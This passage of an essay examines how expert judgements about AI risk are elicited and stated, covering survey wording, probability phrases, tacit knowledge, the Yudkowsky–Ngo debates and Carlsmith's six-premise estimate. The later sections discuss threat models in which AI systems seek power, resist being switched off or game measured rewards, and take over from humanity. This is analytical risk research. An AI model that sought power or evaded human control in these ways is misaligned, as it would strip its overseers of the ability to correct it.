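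The usual remedy is to average the answers to differently worded questions. The 2016 and 2023 surveys combine answers to questions that fix a year with answers to questions that fix a probability, and a reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), also combines answers about tasks with answers about occupations. Averaging stops the result from depending on one arbitrary choice of wording, but the average of 2047 and 2116 may be a date that hardly any respondent would have given to either question.

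Changes in the forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the dates. AI Impacts has kept its survey wording almost identical, so comparing two years largely cancels out any bias that pushes every year's answers in the same direction. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years closer, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years closer. Even the later of the two 2023 answers about tasks, 34 years ahead, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years ahead. Researchers clearly came to expect these advances sooner, however they interpreted the questions.

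### The 5% median for extinction

The survey's best-known result is a median of 5% for something like human extinction. AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw one of three versions:

- Future AI advances cause it (median 5%).
- Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years (median 5%).
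- Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it (median 10%).

The third event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts randomly assigned different people to each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups should have held similar views. A likely explanation is that naming a mechanism made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because people favour round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

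In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), several AI researchers objected to the whole approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said that many took the existential-risk perspective for granted, and that some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, partly because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Judging by the 10% median, specifying a mechanism might well have raised the answers.

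Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts' sample left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that people who were keen to be heard, or who got less email, were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace responds to the worry about self-selection. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people with a strong prior concern about extinction can't have produced the headline figure.

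That answers Mitchell well, but it also supports Dietterich. Someone who can't remember thinking about the subject has no settled credence for a survey to record. If the median among such people is the same as everyone else's, 5% may just be what a person writes when a bad outcome seems unlikely but not absurd. The public's answer of 5% for extinction from all causes is also consistent with this.

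O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided asking for probabilities, arguing that doing so hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In mid-2024 they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked each to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, which the team coded separately. This result is compatible with a 5% median for extinction. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and a flood of AI misinformation at 95% may well name misinformation as the bigger worry, particularly if she expects it sooner.

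O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis included 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, and the researchers assume there was some self-selection.

### Does "5%" mean something much smaller?

Grace also considers whether AI researchers, like the public, write "5%" when they mean something closer to one in a million. She thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem. A person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if the people at 5% were confused while the people at 10% or 50% meant what they wrote. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the enormous drop only once, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. She would also expect people who think about the subject for longer to come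 across other small probabilities and lower their estimates, but respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. It rules out rounding, but rounding doesn't explain the public's answers either, since the people who moved to 1 in 15 million had started from a median of 5%. Selection is a problem for the last argument, because people who find the risk negligible tend to stop thinking about it. The point about the rest of the distribution is stronger. A researcher who answers 50% is not confused about small numbers, and enough researchers gave high answers that some substantial concern must be real. The median is the least secure part of the result, because it falls among the people whose "5%" could most easily mean "small".

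Grace concedes that experts give inconsistent predictions when a question is framed differently, and that it isn't clear what respondents had in mind, since some mentioned bad outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. In Scientific American's paraphrase, headlines after the survey reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace defends the survey on the narrower ground that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

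### When a share of votes became a probability

Researchers can also misreport an answer that respondents gave in good faith. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of several hundred experts. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario.

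The 23% was the experts' forecast of a vote share, not of that chance. As Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the experts were asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard compared this to a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote. The candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%.

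Three imaginary panellists could all have answered 23%:

| | Credence in rapid progress | Expected share voting "rapid" if it happens | Expected share voting "rapid" if it does not | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Ben | 15% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| Cleo | 0% | n/a | 23% | 23% |

Ana trusts the panel to be unanimous and right, so her two numbers are the same. Ben expects the panel to be split whatever happens (0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 20 = 23). Cleo is sure progress will not be rapid but thinks nearly a quarter of her colleagues will say it was.

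Even Ana might not have written 23%. She thinks the share will be either 100% or 0%, and that 0% is much more likely. The institute scored answers by squared error, as the Brier score does, and under that rule her best answer is the average, 23%. If it had scored them by the absolute difference between forecast and result, her best answer would have been 0%. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one panellist later said he had misread it.

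By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This statement is true, but readers still can't work out the experts' own credences from their answers.

One of the report's authors, replying to Bouchard in a personal capacity, explained that the roundabout question allows the institute to reward accuracy. People in 2030 may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. The institute could score this question, but it didn't get the direct answer that most readers wanted, though it could have asked for both.

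Bouchard also objected that the slowest scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panellists had no slower option, so they might have taken this one as the least that a sensible person would expect. The report's author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. No second group saw a different set of scenarios, so there is no way to tell how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers.

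### How readers interpret words

Wording also affects how readers interpret the result. After Sherman Kent found how differently his colleagues had understood "a serious possibility", he wanted to give each phrase a fixed meaning. In his scheme, "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. He recalled that many analysts resisted. He called them the "poets" and thought they would rather choose a phrase for its sound than be held to a number.

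The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a similar scheme, in which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" one above 90%. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested it by giving people sentences from an IPCC report and asking what probability the authors had in mind. Even when readers had the IPCC's definitions, they interpreted the phrases as less extreme than intended. They took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean well above the intended maximum of 10%. A later study by Budescu's group, with samples from 24 countries, found the same pattern. In both studies, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the number beside the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

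If readers treat statements about AI in the same way, describing probabilities in words will make experts seem to agree more than they do. Readers may take "extinction is very unlikely" to mean 15% when the expert meant 0.01%, and "very likely" to mean 75% when the expert meant 99%. Most of the disagreement about AI risk is at the low end, over whether the risk is 0.01%, 1% or 10%, and English has few phrases that distinguish these figures.

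Readers also interpret vague words according to what they already believe. In 1986 Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more common event. In Budescu's 2009 experiment, interpretations varied with readers' politics and their views on climate change. So when an expert calls the risk from AI "significant", a worried reader and a sceptical one can each take that to mean roughly their own estimate, and neither will learn whether the expert disagrees with them.

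### "20%" and "1 in 5"

Numbers solve much of this problem, but their format also matters. In 2000, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a psychiatric hospital. Some read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, and 21% of them refused to discharge him. Others read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one, and 41% refused. Slovic's explanation is that people picture violent patients when they read "20 out of every 100" but not when they read "20%". The participants assessed risk for a living, so expertise evidently gives limited protection against this effect.

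The evidence is mixed on whether "1 in 5" is easier to understand than "20%", though people who write about risk often recommend it for that reason. Frequencies help people solve problems that combine several probabilities, such as working out how many of those who test positive for a disease have it. But "1 in X" can make single risks harder to compare, because a larger X means a smaller risk. In a 1999 study by David Grimes and Gillian Snively, 73% of women could say which of 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000 was the greater risk, but only 56% could do so for 1 in 384 and 1 in 112. Percentages avoid this problem but become hard to interpret when they are very small. Most people would struggle to say at a glance whether a 0.0003% risk is larger or smaller than the risk of being killed by lightning.

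Slovic's result may also explain a small part of the 750,000-fold drop. If "1 in 20" feels more alarming than "5%", a person who wants to convey that extinction is unlikely will choose a larger X. A frequency is also an odd way to express the risk of human extinction, because there is no group of similar cases to count, as there is with hospital patients.

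## Judgement that experts cannot put into words

An expert can give reasons for her credence, but those she can state may explain only part of why she holds it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of recognising a familiar face, which most people could pick out of a crowd of thousands, usually without being able to say how. The grounds for an expert's tacit judgement are similarly hard to state.

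An expert may be unable to put part of her judgement about AI risk into words because she has not yet worked out how, or because nobody ever could. A longer essay or a good interviewer might get that part across in the first case, but neither would help in the second.

### Building a laser from written instructions

In the best-known study of the problem, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970, when nobody else had got such a laser to work above about half an atmosphere. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. It was easy to tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique by checking whether its laser worked.

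In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a type of gas laser called a TEA laser. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though a considerable literature existed by then and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. The person teaching them also had to have built a laser. Scientists twice described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

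Secrecy was part of the explanation. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that visitors would not think to ask about the important details.

Often, though, the builders did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible, but another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and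 both lasers worked perfectly well.

Collins warned that he had probably picked an unusually favourable case for his thesis. The field was new, so hardly anyone had learned its tricks as a student, and it was experimental, so much of the skill was in visible objects. Written instructions also improved, and by 1974 one article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but a laboratory that tried to follow it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances.

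Research on AI risk is also a young field and may have the same problem. But it has no test like switching on the laser, so a reader who has misunderstood an argument about superintelligence can go years without finding out.

### Knowledge that is unstated and knowledge that is unstatable

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) divided what scientists learn from each other in person into five kinds. Only some of these are impossible in principle to write down.

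| Kind | Why a reader misses it | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realise that the reader needs telling, and the reader does not know what to ask | Yes, once each has watched the other work |
| Ostensive | The reader needs to see it pointed out, or to feel it | Not in words or pictures alone |
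| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without knowing that it is important | Only after someone discovers that it matters |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their own language grammatically | Not at present, and perhaps never |

An expert may think her knowledge is of the last kind when most of it belongs in the first two rows. Putting that knowledge into words can still be slow. According to the business blog Commoncog, researchers who study how experts make decisions often need weeks or months to draw out what one kind of expertise consists of.

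Readers also cannot always use what an expert writes down. Polanyi gave a formula for riding a bicycle, in which the cyclist corrects a lean by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. The formula describes what cyclists do, and a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by it, but no human could. Similarly, a reader might recite every step of an alignment researcher's argument and still be unable to judge a new case as the researcher would.

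In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), the philosopher Tim Thornton doubts that one of Collins's later examples involves knowledge at all. Early laser builders copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without knowing that its length mattered. Thornton's reason is that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead, and the builders had only copied a feature that happened to work. The same doubt applies to any field whose members pick up habits of thought from each other. A habit that nobody can explain may be hidden expertise or something that everyone copied from the same person, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

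### Kulveit's argument

In *Limits to Legibility* (2022), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues that some of the main disagreements about AI alignment come from judgement that people cannot, at least for now, set out in steps. He compares human experts to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its two main parts were a tree search, which worked through possible sequences of moves, and a neural network, which rated how promising a position was. Anyone could print out the search and follow it. The network, however, had learned from a huge number of games, and nobody could say which games were responsible for which rating. If asked for the reasons behind a move, the programmers could show the search, but Kulveit thinks this would leave out the most important part.

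His argument about people has four premises:

1. Mastery of a field often consists largely of a trained sense of how good a position is.
2. That sense depends on more cases than anyone could list, so an expert cannot explain it transparently.
3. People often reach a conclusion by one mental process and produce the justification by another, afterwards.
4. Refuting the justification therefore need not change the expert's mind, and often should not, because the trained sense may be more accurate than the argument was.

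Kulveit imagines an adviser who feels that a certain person would not benefit from a popular productivity system. Asked why, the adviser cites some studies he saw discussed on Twitter. His questioner points out that the studies are weak, and he gives in. His feeling came from having met about a hundred people in similar situations, and he has given up that evidence because he lost an argument about studies that had not shaped his view.

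An audience can make the opposite mistake and be persuaded by a justification that played no part in the expert's judgement. Programmers could have AlphaGo display a few sequences of moves that it picked because they agreed with its network's rating of a move. The sequences might convince you that the move was good, but you would have only a superficial idea of why AlphaGo chose it.

Kulveit applies this to the long disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, both of whom have thought about AI safety for more than a decade. He thinks much of it comes down to "taste", which affects how much weight each gives to an argument and how good or bad each thinks a possible future would be. A newcomer reading them is like a Go novice listening to two grandmasters disagree about a board position. The novice could at least ask the grandmasters to play each other, but Yudkowsky and Christiano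 are on the same side, so they have no game that would settle their disagreement.

He still thinks society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. He would also like experts who rely on a trained sense to say what experience trained it.

### How well the premises hold

DeepMind's own results can be used to check the first premise. In 2017 the company reported the playing strength of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, on the Elo scale used in chess and Go. The network alone, choosing moves without any search, scored 3,055, close to the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. With search, it scored 5,185. A player that far behind would be expected to win about one game in 200,000. So a trained sense was enough for professional play, but working through the consequences step by step made play far stronger. The search used the network to assess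 the positions it reached, so it was not an independent line of reasoning. Still, the comparison is a strong reason for an expert with good intuitions to reason explicitly as well, and she can write that reasoning down.

The second premise fits Go better than it fits alignment. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's rating network on 30 million positions, each from a different game. An alignment researcher has seen perhaps a few dozen proposals fail, and some experiments on existing models, and she could list many of them. Her sense of the subject also draws on everything else she has learned, from programming to history, which she could not list in full. But the further her evidence is from AI, the less clear it is that it has trained her to judge AI.

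There is good evidence that people can do what the third premise describes and give reasons that did not cause their judgement. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they often explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had. Such a feature cannot have caused the original choice. But these were quick choices between strangers' faces, and the experiment does not show how often researchers do the same when explaining a view they have held for ten years.

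Kulveit also warns that people who try to reason only in ways they can justify will reason worse. In a classic 1991 experiment, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had about fifty students taste five strawberry jams, which experts for *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each one, and the other half wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of the group that gave reasons had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for the other group. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people notice the reasons that are easiest to put into words, and then shift their preferences to match them.

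The experts in that study had scored the jams on 16 characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma. Their judgement served as the standard, so analysis evidently had not ruined it. The experiment therefore suggests that giving reasons harms the judgement of people who lack the vocabulary for it, which is a narrower claim than Kulveit's.

Later work also limits the result. In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. Schooler had found a related effect in 1990 using Polanyi's own example, faces. People who described a bank robber they had seen on video were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014 and confirmed the effect, but its size depended heavily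 on timing. The drop was 16 points if people wrote the description just before the line-up, and only 4 points if they wrote it straight after the video. Estimating the risk from AI is more like estimating the length of a river than recognising a face, since both estimates involve combining several pieces of knowledge. These experiments therefore give an expert on AI risk little reason to fear that explaining her view will make it less accurate.

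The fourth premise depends on how much weight each kind of evidence carries. Suppose a researcher, before considering her evidence, would put the odds that a safety method will fail at 1 to 9, or 10%. She has both a trained sense and an argument that it will fail. The strength of each is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the method will fail than if it will not.

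| | Trained sense | Argument | Credence with both | Credence after someone refutes the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense does most of the work | 6 | 1.5 | 50% | 40% |
| Argument does most of the work | 1.5 | 6 | 50% | 14% |

The table assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Kulveit is right that the credence of the researcher in the first row should hardly change. But a researcher in the second row who has misjudged her own reasons will also hardly change her credence, and will give the same explanation.

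The fourth premise also requires the trained sense to be accurate, and the comparison with Go is weakest here. A Go player who misjudges positions finds out by losing games. Kulveit's adviser had similar feedback, and could say that his earlier feelings of this kind had turned out right more than half the time. An alignment researcher can find out whether an experiment on a present model came out as she expected, whether AI progressed as fast as she forecast, and whether colleagues found a hole in her proposal. She has not yet been able to find out whether she is right about superintelligence, and regular feedback is one of the main conditions for reliable intuition. Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement also shows that long experience is not enough here. If both rely on a trained sense and reach very different answers, at least one of them has a sense that a decade of work has not corrected.

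### Yudkowsky and Ngo

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky began a series of written discussions on Discord, and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published the transcripts. Ngo thought it plausible that people could build AI systems that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Such systems might help to solve alignment before anyone built more dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thought that understanding the world and pursuing goals in it had too much in common to separate in this way. He said that a system trained to drive red cars would also be able to drive blue ones, whether its developers liked it or not.

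Ngo asked what the abilities had in common. Yudkowsky replied that he had not had much luck explaining this, and that some things "defeat my abilities as an explainer". He thought people might need to do homework exercises before they could see one structure turning up in many places, but he had not worked out what the exercises should be. He recalled Richard Feynman's story about physics students who had memorised how light becomes polarised when it reflects off "a medium with an index", but did not realise that this applied to sunlight on the sea outside until Feynman told them to look at the water. Yudkowsky also believed that he had a particular mathematical talent for seeing this structure, so others would need more exercises than he had.

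He had already tried describing the dangerous thing abstractly, as a search for inputs whose results score highly on some measure. He had also asked people to imagine a broken time machine that produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips, so that they would stop picturing a mind with human limitations. He had considered walking people through a series of failed designs for an AI that lets you switch it off, but people who gave up one design tended to come back with a more complicated one, like inventors of perpetual motion machines. He was also working with the researcher Ajeya Cotra on another attempt to convey the same intuitions.

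When these attempts failed, Yudkowsky argued that even without knowing the details, Ngo should be able to see that learning them would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. When they returned to this argument in a later discussion, Ngo said that learning more had moved him the other way. He had once found the argument that AI would advance suddenly because humans had fairly convincing. He found it less so after studying how humans came to differ from chimpanzees, because part of the cause was a sharp cultural change that would not recur in AI.

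The argument also has a logical problem. If Ngo expected learning more to move him towards Yudkowsky's view, he should have moved at once, because a credence should already reflect how its holder expects to revise it. But his only evidence that learning more would move him was Yudkowsky's word, so accepting the argument would have been a form of deference.

The transcripts also contain a rough test of whether Ngo could judge new cases as Yudkowsky would. Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict why Yudkowsky considered having AI do science much riskier than having it prove theorems. Ngo guessed first that humans would have to understand and judge the results, and then that science requires a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky accepted both factors and added that an AI scientist might have to plan experiments, which Ngo had not mentioned.

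Three days after the first conversation, Ngo asked why a planning system could not produce plans without pursuing goals. Yudkowsky called this another "look at the water" moment and asked what Ngo thought he would say. Ngo predicted he would say that an AI trained on human feedback on its plans will learn to produce plans that get good feedback, which may not be good plans. Yudkowsky answered instead that the danger would remain even if training worked perfectly, because any plan that reliably steers the world towards an outcome is dangerous, whatever produced it. Ngo had learned to anticipate many of Yudkowsky's points, but not the one Yudkowsky cared about most at that moment.

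Yudkowsky also had trouble summarising Ngo's position. When Ngo asked him to try, he replied that he was not sure he could do so without caricaturing it. He attributed his difficulty in explaining his own view to the depth of his subject, but he considered Ngo's view shallower and was still unsure he could restate it fairly. Part of the problem may be that the two started so far apart.

One exercise did seem to help. Ngo had suggested a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, then asked him to imagine giving it a description of the actual world as though it were hypothetical. Without any other change, its plans would now work in reality. Ngo said they were getting closer to the same page. Other work suggests that well-chosen examples can teach what nobody can explain. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues picked out chess positions that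 illustrated ideas used by AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing successor to AlphaGo, and had four leading grandmasters study the moves it chose. All four then did better on new positions of the same type. Four players is a very small sample, and chess has the advantage that a strong program can check the answers.

Only part of the gap was tacit. Yudkowsky had specific ideas about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but would not publish them. He said that stating a true theory of how to build AGI does the world a disservice, and that an argument based on a false one is unsound. Collins calls this concealed knowledge, and readers cannot learn it however well Yudkowsky writes. Mismatched salience also contributed to the gap. Yudkowsky later noted that he had come with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, while Ngo had come with questions,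 so some of Yudkowsky's replies looked evasive.

Yudkowsky also asked readers not to describe any one of his points as his main argument, because he chooses his arguments to address whatever the other person finds hard to accept. This is a second reason Kulveit's warning applies to these transcripts. They contain the arguments Yudkowsky thought Ngo needed, and someone might refute them all without addressing the ones Yudkowsky's own view depends on.

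### "Deep knowledge" and the objection that it means "Trust me"

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, read thirteen years of Yudkowsky's writing to work out what he meant by a deep understanding of intelligence. In Shimi's reconstruction, deep knowledge is a compact causal account of which kinds of hypotheses tend to be right. It seldom lets you predict exactly what will happen, and is much more useful for ruling out what cannot. Someone who understands thermodynamics can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part. A person with only shallow knowledge has noticed a trend but does not know what causes it. If a restaurant dish has been excellent twenty times, you may expect it to be excellent again, but you won't know whether to worry when the chef changes.

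Yudkowsky's favourite example is Einstein, who arrived at general relativity largely by thinking about what a law of physics should look like. Even this example involves more correction from data than Yudkowsky acknowledged. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Einstein spent over a year on a wrong theory and abandoned it partly because it failed to match the orbit of Mercury. The theory implied that the orbit should shift by about 18 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws predicted, but astronomers had observed about 43. Shimi replied that Einstein had still ruled out nearly all possible theories by reasoning alone. That seems right, but Einstein's deep knowledge only got him close to the answer, and he needed an observation to find out that his theory was still wrong.

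A commenter on Shimi's reconstruction objected that Yudkowsky kept telling people that they could not understand until they had done the homework, and that he could not tell them what the homework was. The commenter wrote that all of this reduced to "Trust me," so a reader should update only as far as Yudkowsky's general record and intelligence justify. In the commenter's view, science consists of publishing the homework so that other people can find the mistakes.

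Shimi said he had first reacted the same way, but he thought that readers could partly check such knowledge. They could ask which successful theories it is supposed to summarise, and whether those theories follow from it without extra assumptions. They could then apply it to a different problem and see whether it rules out a large share of the possible answers. This would take a lot of work, and Shimi did not blame anyone for declining to do it, but declining does not show that the knowledge cannot be checked.

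A principle can pass his checks, by being coherent and explaining the past, and still fail in a new domain. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in a second discussion. Ngo said that people easily overestimate how strongly the evidence supports an elegant theory, and that making predictions that could fail is almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky conceded that his case was weaker than the case for thermodynamics, and said that if it were that strong, they would not be having the debate.

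Yudkowsky's record of predictions is of limited help. When Ngo asked what he had forecast between about 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before AGI, he answered, "not especially that come to mind", and said that his model did not usually allow such forecasts. He counted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a point in his favour against the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for each domain. Ngo accepted that, but also counted GPT-3 against Yudkowsky, since it could do some reasoning while showing little sign of pursuing goals. To judge how GPT-3 bears on Yudkowsky's theory, a reader needs to know what the theory implied beforehand, and Yudkowsky had written down little that would settle this.

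Scientists do sometimes accept "trust me". In a case described in Collins's later study, they did so after two weeks together. A group in Moscow had long reported that sapphire crystals could ring for a very long time after being struck, with a quality factor of up to 400 million. No Western laboratory had got above about 50 million. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high measurement, but the Glasgow team came away certain that the Russian results were right. They stayed certain even after three weeks of failed attempts with a crystal the Russian had left them, which he then admitted was not as good as he had said. In June 1999, when he was back in Glasgow, they finally measured more than 100 million.

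The team had become convinced after only a few days in Moscow, where they saw how carefully the Russians worked. Their leader told Collins that he had also come to trust the Russian visitor by working beside him in Glasgow. The visitor's small adjustments improved the apparatus, and when he said a change would make it worse, it did. The 2021 discussions contain few small predictions like these that a reader can check, and most are about what Yudkowsky or Ngo would say next.

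### Views that nobody had written down

Yudkowsky has spent many years trying to explain his view, but many other experts have hardly tried, and some of what they leave out has just never been written down. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, because many ideas in the field existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and what mistakes the field had made. He asked the experts to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others.

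McLean learned a good deal by asking simple questions. He found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected, and more division than an outsider might infer. Seven respondents broadly accepted the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's large language models, while four expected something quite different. One of the doubters, Daniel Filan, gave an ordinary argument that anyone can follow and dispute. He asked McLean to imagine that Google could hire an unlimited number of graduates, and argued that it still could not automate the whole company because it would soon run out of people to supervise them.

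McLean describes the results as his own interpretation of a loose set of conversations. The counts are minimums, since he did not raise every topic with everyone, and his respondents understood some of the questions differently. An interview records only what people are able to say, so it cannot show how much they were unable to say. It also cannot show whether Filan doubts that language models will be enough because of the graduates, or thought of the graduates because he already had doubts.

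The sample also includes no one from MIRI, whose members' views are supposed to be the hardest to convey. McLean approached several of them, but none was available. Many of his respondents criticised the institute, and one of the most common complaints about the field was that it relied too much on highly theoretical arguments.

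## Breaking a judgement into premises with probabilities

An interview can bring out an expert's reasons, but it usually doesn't show how much each one contributes to her credence. She can show this by writing her view as a chain of premises and giving each one a conditional probability, meaning the probability that it is true if all the earlier ones are. The product of these probabilities is the chance that every premise is true. For example, if she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 40% chance that the organisers will call off a match if it rains, she must put the chance that it rains and the match is called off at 20%. Breaking a credence into premises is the most explicit way to write it down, because a reader can replace one number with their own and see how the result changes.

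### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example for AI risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that go on to disempower humanity permanently. He focused on what he calls APS systems (Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

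| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
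| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one that begins when somebody builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity.

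He also gave reasons for each number. On the third premise, for instance, he worried that developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, and he thought lawsuits, regulation and fear for their own safety would make companies wary of systems they didn't trust. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so AI could do that much damage without coming close to taking over.

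Small changes to the premises' probabilities make a large difference to their product. Raising each one by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, takes the result from 5% to 13%, and lowering each by ten points takes it to 1.6%. Few people could tell by introspection whether they believe a claim like the third premise at 40% or at 50%, so someone who agreed with Carlsmith's reasoning could have ended up at either 1.6% or 13%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He added that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

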